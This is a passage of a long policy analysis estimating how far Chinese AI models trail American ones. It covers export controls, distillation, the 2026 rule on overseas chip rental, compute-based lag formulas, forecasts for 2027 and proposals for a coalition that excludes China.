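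Export controls on chips don't directly block distillation, because the teacher model runs in a data centre outside China and the follower receives text. Lambert describes paid access to a model as a way to get more compute without buying chips. Anthropic replies that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it too. But the imitation step needs few chips. Training a model with V4 Pro's 49 billion active parameters on 400 billion copied tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1% of V4 Pro's training compute. Anthropic's argument is stronger for the stages before and after imitation, because a follower needs chips to build a base model large enough to absorb what it copies and to run its own reinforcement learning.

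To stop distillation, American companies would have to control who uses their models. Anthropic says its latest defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it warns that this may not last. Moonshot has reportedly begun to copy from Google's and Meta's models instead, so one company's defences can shift the copying to another company's models. If distillation closes half the gap and the new defences hold across the industry, Chinese models trained from late 2026 onwards should fall several months further behind. But the American limits on overseas rental took effect in the same period, so a longer lag could be due to either.

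## How much of the lag do the chip limits cause?

The chip limits probably cause at least a couple of months of the lag and could cause nearly all of it. Nobody can observe how the same Chinese companies would have done with the same money and unlimited access to chips, so the best substitutes are a rough model of how many months of delay a compute shortage causes and the few times China's access to chips changed.

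### Other reasons to be behind

Chinese developers trailed American ones before the controls began. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020. Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai released GLM-130B in August 2022, two months before the first controls. They had trained it on 768 A100s, which any Chinese company could then buy, and they compared it mainly with GPT-3. The lag was about two years by that comparison. Huawei had announced a model of GPT-3's size in April 2021, but size alone is weak evidence of capability.

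There is no useful period before the controls to compare with, because ChatGPT set off the rush of investment in language models in November 2022, a month after the first controls, and DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023. The lag has averaged seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so it has probably shrunk under the controls. The controls may still have had an effect, since late starters often catch up quickly at first and the first year's rules allowed exports of the H800 chip.

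Chinese AI companies also have less money. 80,000 Hours reports that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most of them give their best models away. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. But export controls could also contribute to that gap, since a company that can't buy chips will spend little on them. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can pay for AI out of their other businesses, and their orders for $35 billion worth of graphics cards suggest that they would have bought better chips if they could. Lack of money probably limits the start-ups more, and they made several of the best Chinese models.

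There is less evidence of a talent shortage. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing share stay there to work. Many of the others work for American companies, so this is a crude measure of the talent in Chinese labs. Anthropic calls that talent "world-class" and says that a lack of compute is what holds the labs back. Anthropic has a reason to say so because it campaigns for tighter controls, but DeepSeek's published engineering supports the point about talent.

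The lag may instead come from Chinese developers' lack of experience. In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. This was one founder's guess, made before DeepSeek released V3, and the gap in methods has probably narrowed since.

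These causes affect one another. A developer with few chips can run fewer experiments, so it learns more slowly, and investors may put less money into a company that can't buy the hardware it needs. Beijing also caused part of the chip shortage by restricting imports of the H20 and telling companies to hold off buying the H200.

### What a shortage of compute costs in months

Suppose that the leader's effective compute (operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows g-fold every year and that the follower always has 1/R as much. The follower then has today what the leader had at an earlier date, and the time between the two again depends on the logarithm of R:

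lag = ln R / ln g years.

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in leading training runs grows four to five times a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Taking 5 × 3 gives g = 15. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in compute at 16 to 1, so the lag would be

ln 16 / ln 15 = 2.77 / 2.71 ≈ 1.02 years,

or about 12 months. With R = 4 it would be about 6. Every doubling of the ratio adds about three months, whether it goes from 2 to 4 or from 16 to 32.

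The result is close to the published estimate that compute alone would put China 13 months behind. 80,000 Hours attributes that estimate to "researchers" without naming them or describing their method. The formula gives exactly 13 months if g is 13 instead of 15, so the researchers may have done a similar calculation. If so, the agreement shows only that they used similar inputs.

The growth rate is disputed. One commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated from the post's data that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year. The commenter thought this overstated progress in methods, but that threefold was too low. Replacing 3 with 16 raises g to 80, and a ratio of 16 then produces a lag of under eight months. That is close to the measured lag, so distillation would explain little of it.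 However, costs fall partly because later developers distil earlier models, so this growth rate already includes some of the effect of distillation.

The ratio of 16 is also uncertain, because it may count only the chips that companies own. ChinaTalk's count, which includes smuggled and rented chips, gives China 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of some 20 million sold worldwide. If American companies use 70% of the 20 million, the ratio is 5 and the lag is about seven months.

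A more basic weakness of using national totals is that each country's chips are divided among many companies, which use them for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training. Individual training runs differ by more than the totals do. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, is about 50 times what DeepSeek used for V4 Pro nine months later. American runs from the same month as V4 Pro were presumably larger than Grok 4's. Even a ratio of 50 would imply a lag of 17 months, but CAISI measured a lag of eight. The size of the final run is therefore a poor guide to the lag. xAI may have used far more compute than it needed, or DeepSeek may have had a lot of help from better methods and other companies' models.

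### How large would the gap be without the controls?

The formula makes it easy to separate the controls from everything else. If the ratio would have been R₀ without them, they account for

ln (R / R₀) / ln g years.

The hard part is choosing R₀. Assuming that Chinese companies would buy chips in proportion to their AI revenue suggests a ratio of about 10. Their purchases when they had more freedom suggest a lower one. In November 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and the other destinations affected by that autumn's rules had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue over the previous few quarters. If Chinese companies had kept buying 20% of the world's AI chips while American companies bought 60%, the ratio would be 3.

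| Actual ratio | Ratio without controls | Lag from the compute gap | Part due to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 12 months | 2 months |
| 16 | 3 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 3 | 7 months | 2 months |

The table leaves out the combination of an actual ratio of 5 and a ratio of 10 without controls, because it would mean the controls had increased China's supply. If the actual ratio is 5, Chinese companies already use more compute than you would expect from their AI revenue, so revenue can't be what limits them.

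Purchases are probably the better guide, since the companies that buy most of China's chips don't depend on AI revenue. But the purchase figure is old, and American spending has grown enormously since. It also includes chips that companies stockpiled because they expected a ban. Without controls, the ratio would probably be between 3 and 10.

These figures describe the lag from compute alone. The estimate that distillation is worth a fourfold increase in chips would shorten each lag by about six months. At a ratio of 16, today's lag would be six months, which matches the measured lag. Without controls, the lag would be four months if the ratio were 10, and Chinese developers would be roughly level with American ones if it were 3. The controls would account for a third of the measured lag in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. If *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* is right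 that copying is not the main driver of Chinese progress, either something else is shortening the lag by those six months or the ratio of 16 is too high.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers mostly blame chips. In the 36Kr interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Money was less of a problem for DeepSeek than for most start-ups, because a hedge fund that Liang also founded funded it.

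At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said that "the gap is actually widening", according to the investment newsletter TheWhiteBox in its *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two*. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders. Bloomberg reported that this was because he thought American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute and could spend much of it on research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. A compute advantage of 10 to 100 times would mean a lag of 10 to 20 months under the formula, so either Lin exaggerated or Chinese developers make up for much of the shortage in other ways.

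When DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, it said that a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many requests V4 Pro could serve, and that the price would drop sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in quantity. DeepSeek was describing a shortage of computing power for inference. A developer can have enough chips to train a good model but too few to sell it cheaply, and benchmark scores don't measure that shortage.

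These statements deserve some weight, but blaming an embargo lets executives avoid responsibility for the lag, and a reputation for doing well with few chips helps attract investors. The statements show that the developers feel short of compute, but not how many months the shortage sets them back.

### Nvidia's argument that the controls failed

At a trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years and that Chinese companies had responded by developing their own chips. According to 80,000 Hours, he has also said that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States. He proposes selling China more Nvidia chips so that its developers keep using American technology.

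The conclusion suits Nvidia's business, but the claims behind it have to be judged separately. The controls did fail if they were meant to keep China from building strong models at all. A short lag doesn't show that they failed to delay China, because without them the lag might have been even shorter, or Chinese developers might have been ahead. Nvidia's market share measures its sales, not China's progress in AI. Huang's best point is that the controls gave Huawei customers, though Huawei's output is still small.

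The argument also leaves out that somebody else, usually an American company, buys the chips that China doesn't get. Demand is high enough that Amazon expects to be unable to meet its customers' needs for computing power this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours. While supply is short, sending a chip to China would therefore usually reduce American compute as well as increase China's. Suppose American companies have 16 units of compute and Chinese companies have 1. If one unit goes to China instead of an American buyer, the ratio falls from 16 to 7.5 and the lag from 12 months to 9.

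80,000 Hours disagrees with Huang and says the controls hold China back where authorities enforce them. It wants AI development to slow down, so it has its own position to defend. Its evidence about enforcement concerns trade in servers and doesn't show how much any particular measure delayed a Chinese model.

### When access changed

A sudden change in China's access to chips should be better evidence than averages of how much of the lag the limits cause, but so far there has been a way around each change.

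The October 2023 ban on the H800 left Chinese companies with the roughly 116,000 they already had. They could train as before but couldn't expand as fast as their competitors, so the ban's effect on the lag built up gradually, without a jump at any particular date.

The halt to H20 sales in 2025 lasted only a few months, which was too short to affect training much, and Chinese companies wanted the H20 mainly for inference. The halt may have made serving users slower or more expensive, but it provides almost no evidence about the lag in capability.

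80,000 Hours reports that Malaysia introduced its export permits in July 2025, after Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia itself. China's server imports then fell by 80%, but Chinese developers could still rent the servers that stayed in Malaysia. In the following year, DeepSeek and Moonshot released models apparently trained on Blackwell chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for H200 exports to China in January 2026. This could have tested whether looser limits shorten the lag, but conditions set by the US and Chinese governments kept most of the chips out. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong entered the mainland, they would increase China's compute by about a fifth, based on ChinaTalk's estimate. Under the formula, that would shorten the lag by just under a month.

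### The rule on overseas rental

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a better test because it restricts what is probably China's largest source of compute. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

The controls had not covered renting chips because of how American law defines an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. So a foreign company could own the chips and rent them to Chinese developers, even after the May 2026 guidance (described in Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

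The new rule regulates rental contracts only indirectly. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million in total processing performance, a measure BIS also applies to single chips. About 750 H100s or 330 B200s would reach it.

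This is enough computing power for distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, but not for pre-training a flagship model. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, 750 H800s would need about five months to repeat that model's training and about fourteen months to train V4 Pro. In less than a week, they could train a model with as many active parameters as V4 Pro on 400 billion tokens of such output.

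A customer can't avoid the limit by spreading one job over several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and work as a single unit. Unconnected sites would count separately, but they would be of little use for pre-training. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad points out in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that it is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. In the second case, three customers with 300 H100s each would exceed it.

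The rule still applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that starts providing this much capacity to a Chinese company years later needs permission for the change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble, which extends the requirement to customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company.

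An exception covers computing used only in commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance could presumably use the exception for TikTok's feed if it files the required report with BIS, but not for a cluster that also trains language models.

BIS will decide on licences case by case, so how much compute China loses will depend on decisions it has yet to make, and a generous administration could approve a great deal. Data centres that already provided this much capacity before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence. VOA reports that BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 in guidance of 1 December. According to AnJie Broad, the data centres must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Those that continue without one risk fines or losing their supply of American chips.

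The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the size of the data centre, because the American government considers diversion more likely there. American companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Shipments in transit on 19 November may arrive under the old rules until 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The Financial Times reported in late November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

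According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says in the rule that its older controls always required a licence when a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers such claims about earlier arrangements contestable. If BIS is right, some of the clusters that Chinese developers rented as a legal alternative to smuggled chips were also illegal.

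### The first reported effects

A Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times, describes delays at two companies. One of them, Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. It now hoped to finish training by the end of the year. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size.

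Moonshot is more exposed, because it rents the computing power for training and prefers providers outside China. A person with knowledge of its operations said that Moonshot expected the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all overseas access, and that capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would normally follow in January 2027, but the source expected it around the middle of that year. The Information reported that Moonshot had also abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too if it rents more than the limit.

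If Moonshot released K4 six months late and the extra time did not improve it, Moonshot's lag would grow by about six months. China's lag would grow by less if another Chinese developer released a similar model first.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the longest delays would require a complete loss of overseas access, which hasn't happened. The rule also can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. Z.ai had planned to release it in the month the rule took effect, and existing data centres may continue their services until February. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, which have also slowed Moonshot. GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as its predecessor, which may be another reason for the delay.

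Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the two measures affect different stages of training. Safeguards against distillation slow post-training and therefore the smaller releases between flagships, while limits on rental slow the large pre-training runs. A delay to GLM-5.4 would have suggested that the distillation safeguards were the cause, but either measure could delay GLM-5.5 or K4.

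Comparing companies may help to separate the effects of chip limits from those of safeguards against distillation. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, who combine Nvidia's chips with domestic ones, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA. The safeguards affect both groups. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall further behind after February 2027 than DeepSeek does, that will be better evidence of how much chips matter than any earlier rule change provides. It will still be imperfect, because the companies also differ in how much they copied and how many chips they already have in China.

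## Is the delay likely to grow or shrink?

The lag will probably grow by a few months in 2027, because renting chips overseas and distillation are both becoming harder. After that, much depends on how far AI speeds up AI research and how many chips that research needs. Any forecast deserves caution. Since 2024, some forecasters have expected the lag to be hard to close, and others have expected it to disappear soon. The lag has persisted on Epoch AI's index, but its size has varied.

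### What a month of lag is worth

The cost of a seven-month lag in ability depends on how fast American models improved during those seven months.

One way to measure this is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of

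2^(L / d).

METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months. By July 2026, scaling01 put it at about four months for software engineering. The table shows how much larger a capability gap the same lag produces at the faster pace.

| Lag | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Horizon doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times shorter | 2 times shorter |
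| 7 months | 2 times shorter | 3.4 times shorter |
| 9 months | 2.4 times shorter | 4.8 times shorter |
| 12 months | 3.3 times shorter | 8 times shorter |

Even if the lag stays constant, the absolute difference in the length of tasks the models can handle grows. Suppose the leader can handle 16-hour tasks and that this length doubles every four months. A follower seven months behind can handle tasks of about five hours. A year later, the leader can handle 128-hour tasks and the follower 38-hour tasks, so the difference has grown from 11 hours to 90. The leader's tasks are then 3.4 times as long, but this doesn't make its model 3.4 times as useful, because the value of longer tasks varies and the measurements come mostly from software.

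By contrast, Epoch AI found that the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line, so a constant lag in time means a constant gap in points. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points, roughly the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI.

The actual difference in points has risen and fallen. The table compares strong Chinese models with leading American models of the same period. Most of the scores come from Epoch AI. The scores for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 come from scaling01, who calculated Kimi K3's from early results.

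| Date | Chinese model | American model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.3 | o1, 142.7 | 3 points |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 145.3 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 2 points |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 145.1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 9 points |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.5, about 158 | 6 points |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 155.5 | Claude Fable 5, 160 | 4–5 points |

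Each score is uncertain by several points, so small changes in the gap mean little. The gap grew more sharply in late 2025, when the best Chinese score hardly moved between July and December while Google and OpenAI released much better models. Chinese developers then reversed most of that increase in about seven months. A trend drawn through the first two rows would have predicted a gap of about one point in November 2025, but the actual gap was nine.

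### Chips for experiments and for running agents

A chip shortage doesn't necessarily stop a developer from training one good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many units or try out many other products. RAND expected the controls to "eventually bite harder" as training runs grew, because China would need about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match a cluster of 100,000 B200s.

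Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model a country can run. RAND put the American advantage in compute at about ten to one, though its chart (77% of the world's total for the United States and 12% for China) implies a little over six to one. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run six to ten times as many AI agents. Benchmarks test a single copy, so the lag they measure doesn't include this difference.

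Research needs chips too, because developers have to test their ideas. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers a developer that suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best people in the field, but no extra chips. In the group's model, progress speeds up only 25-fold. OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, according to the same page. The 25-fold figure comes from modelling a situation nobody has observed, but it shows why the group doubts that Chinese talent can make up for missing chips.

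Spending suggests that the difference in compute will stay large. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, Brookings reports, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But the lag grows only if the ratio of US to Chinese compute grows, by about three months for every doubling, according to the formula used earlier for the effect of a compute shortage.

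### AI that helps to build AI

In April 2026, Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the gap might be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. He gave no figures for this use, but Anthropic has published some. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The August and February figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

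Suppose such help doubled the pace of American progress from today, while a Chinese developer seven months behind continued at the old pace. After a year, the American lead would equal 19 months of progress at the old pace. But the lag as usually measured, the time since an American model was at the Chinese model's current level, would be only nine and a half months. That lag wouldn't change at all for the first seven months. The difference in points would start growing immediately, so it would give an earlier warning.

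If the speed-up depends only on how good the models are, the Chinese developer would get the same speed-up seven months later, when its own models reached that level, and the lag would stay at seven months instead of growing. For the lag to keep growing, the speed-up would also have to depend on something China lacks, such as chips to run many agents and test their ideas. The AI Futures Project's bottleneck would have this effect, but it would also limit how much American companies gained from their agents.

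So far, there is little sign that AI has sustained even a doubling of research speed. If it had, and nothing else had changed, the frontier should be rising by about 28 points a year, but Epoch AI still found a steady rise of 14. Progress could also be getting harder, which would hide part of a speed-up. The best hint of acceleration comes from Anthropic alone. scaling01 calculated that its models were improving by 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.

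Direct tests of AI agents as researchers also give mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. AI could therefore write most of a company's code and still speed up its research only modestly, because people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

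### Less rental and less copying

The November 2026 rule on overseas rental and the American companies' safeguards against distillation are the most immediate reasons to expect a longer lag. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA he expects the gap to widen in the near term.

Slower releases alone would have this effect. If a developer is L months behind on the day it releases a model, and it releases one every T months, its average lag is

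L + T / 2,

because the frontier keeps moving until the next release. A doubling of Moonshot's interval to twelve months, which the company expects if it loses all overseas capacity, would add three months to its average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as Kimi K3 was. At a four-month doubling time, three months are worth a factor of about 1.7 in task length.

Chinese developers are already adapting to the chip restrictions. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, a source told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai has found a way to use fewer chips, although American companies could eventually use a similar method.

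### Reasons for a shorter lag

China will have more chips of its own. Inc. Russia reported in August that Z.ai has finished a data centre with at least 10,000 Chinese chips for developing and running its models. Chinese memory, a major bottleneck for Huawei, is also improving. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory one generation behind, but China also has too little of it.

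More chips shorten the lag only if China's supply grows faster than America's. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output of computing power to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on the very generous assumption that Huawei goes from making 800,000 AI chips a year to four million. For that to happen, Nvidia's output would have to grow roughly tenfold in two years. That is a lot to assume, but Huawei would lose ground even if Nvidia's output grew only sixfold. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reached a similar conclusion, though it found Chinese hardware catching up on several measures.

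Open publication helps Chinese developers catch up with one another. People at Chinese AI companies told the newsletter aiproem (*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*) that DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier, and the others close much of the remaining gap through post-training. This keeps the field close together, but it can't put China ahead. Epoch AI points out that a developer with little compute would have to innovate faster than its rivals to take the lead.

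China also has many capable developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens and argues that there is "no single point of failure". If Moonshot's next model is late, DeepSeek or Alibaba may release one, so China's lag can stay short even when each company takes longer between models. But these developers also have to share a scarce supply of chips. The AI Futures Project expected China to stay only three to six months behind because it assumed that China would start pooling its chips in 2026. In that scenario, a single Chinese project has 10% of the world's AI compute and the leading American project has 15 to 20%. By the earlier formula, a difference of that size means a delay of two to three months. Gul's description of the industry in November 2026 shows no such pooling, so China still has this option.

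American companies also held back models in 2026. On 12 June, the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Washington lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that, while they were in force, David Sacks called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models" from OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier in June, he had put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Both statements could be true, because the strongest American model was not available when he made the comparison with GLM-5.2.

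When an American company withholds a model, the measured lag shrinks but the real lag does not. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, cited unreleased American models as a reason to think the gap might be widening. Pauses in training can shorten the real lag. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer and announced a broader pause in September. But a two-week pause shortens the lag by two weeks at most, and by less if another American company takes the lead in the meantime. A pause would have to last for months and include several companies to matter much.

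Finally, extra compute may improve models less than it used to. Stanford's AI Index describes a phase of diminishing technological returns, according to Caixin Global (2026). If the leaders' effective compute grew sixfold a year instead of 15-fold, a 16-to-1 compute advantage would put the follower 19 months behind instead of 12, because the follower would need longer to reach a given level. But the frontier would also advance more slowly, so each month of lag would mean a smaller difference in ability. The total difference in ability would shrink only if each doubling of compute improved ability less than before.

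Some of the apparent convergence comes from tests that have become too easy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the American lead fell from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. Chinese models also improved greatly that year.

Other measurements since 2025 are mixed on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI's estimates of the lag on cyber tasks fell, but *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly longer general lag than the three months Epoch AI had reported in October 2025. Hindustan Times reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A shift towards private tests could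 therefore make the lag seem to grow even if nothing else had changed.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In September 2024, Roey Tzezana of Tel Aviv University put the gap between Chinese and American AI at one year and thought it would be hard to close, according to VietNamNet's *Khoảng cách giữa Trung Quốc và Mỹ trong lĩnh vực AI*. Li Dahai, head of the Chinese start-up ModelBest, noted that no Chinese online model had yet matched GPT-4, which was then 18 months old. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1. Tzezana had partly foreseen this, having expected reasoning methods to ease China's shortage of advanced chips.

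Expectations then shifted toward parity. In spring 2025, RAND wrote that China would "likely match" American models that year. That summer, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap had shrunk from over a year to less than three months, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網's *中國AI勢不可擋！從追趕到超越 中美差距縮短至3個月*. Yet in November the best Chinese models were about nine points behind on Epoch AI's index, and in July 2026 scaling01's trend lines still showed a gap of nearly three months on Artificial Analysis's index.

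RAND can cite a different measure, Stanford's AI Index, which says the gap "has effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, as Business Today (2026) reports. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese developer would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard, which is similarly hard to judge. Kimi K3 briefly led Arena's front-end board in July, but that fulfills the prediction only if the board counts as major and the lead lasted long enough.

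The AI Futures Project's forecast of a three-to-six-month delay through 2028 has been fairly accurate, though slightly low compared with CAISI's estimates of six and eight months. A forecaster who had predicted about seven months every year since 2023 would probably have done as well as any of them on Epoch AI's measure. That is a reason to expect only moderate change in 2027, but the past averages come from years when Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad and copy American models with less resistance.

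McGuire made a bolder prediction for the Council on Foreign Relations in April 2026, that the lead would be "measured in years, not months" if Washington closed all the loopholes in the controls. At the growth rate used earlier, 15-fold a year, a two-year lag requires a compute ratio of 15², or 225 to 1. If China had only Huawei's output, at 2% of Nvidia's, and American companies bought 70% of Nvidia's chips, the ratio would be 35 to 1 and the lag about 16 months. The chips China already has would shorten that lag, so a lead of several years would need another cause, such as AI research that speeds up only in the United States.

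Several forecasts can soon be checked. In June 2026, Elon Musk expected a Chinese rival to Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang Jie replied that it would come sooner (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). The delay to GLM-5.5 has made it harder for Z.ai to prove Tang right. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01's trend lines showed Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and China overtaking the United States late that year, but on Epoch AI's scale they showed no crossover. Anthropic's 18-point lead over Moonshot in late November makes the February date very unlikely.

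### What to watch in 2027

The most useful test is the date when a Chinese model reaches 161 points on Epoch AI's scale, the score scaling01 estimates for Mythos Preview. The trend for China as a whole puts that date between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027 (90% range). The table lists this and other results that would suggest the delay is growing or shrinking.

| Observation | Supports a growing lag | Supports a shrinking lag |
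|---|---|---|
| First Chinese model at Mythos Preview's level | After mid-June 2027 | By the end of 2026 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | Arrives in mid-2027 or later | Arrives early in 2027, closer to the frontier than K3 was |
| Pace of American progress on Epoch AI's scale | Clearly above 14 points a year, with China's unchanged | At or below 14, with China's higher |
| Training on Chinese chips | Long runs fail or remain far from the frontier | A model trained only on Chinese chips comes within months of the frontier |
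| Private tests | The lag grows beyond eight to ten months | The lag falls towards the figure for public tests |

Training on Chinese chips will matter most in the longer term. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at a level close to that of the leading Western developers. Chan considers models trained entirely on domestic chips "the real benchmark going forward". He expects developers who have already adapted to these chips to have a head start, and thinks switching to them could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The restrictions could therefore lengthen the delay in 2027 but affect it less by the end of the decade.

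If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped training for several months, the lag would shrink even if Chinese progress had slowed. Tracking each country's score separately is therefore better than relying on the lag in months.

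## Which aims could a coalition without China reach?

A coalition without China could probably gain months for defensive work and have room to slow down briefly. It could not keep dangerous capabilities from China permanently, and there is little evidence that controlling chips has given anyone influence over how Beijing develops AI.

### Proposals for and against exclusion

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described such a coalition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", democracies would secure the chip supply chain, block or delay their adversaries' access to it and use AI to become militarily superior. They would share the benefits with countries that supported them, until even their adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from 2026, proposes that members trade chips and chipmaking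 machines freely, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another against hostile AI. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei would begin with like-minded democracies and hopes that the whole world eventually joins.

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to an existing coalition. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. They promised to cooperate on secure supplies, from minerals to chips, but set no terms for AI development. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, took part in the first meeting without signing.

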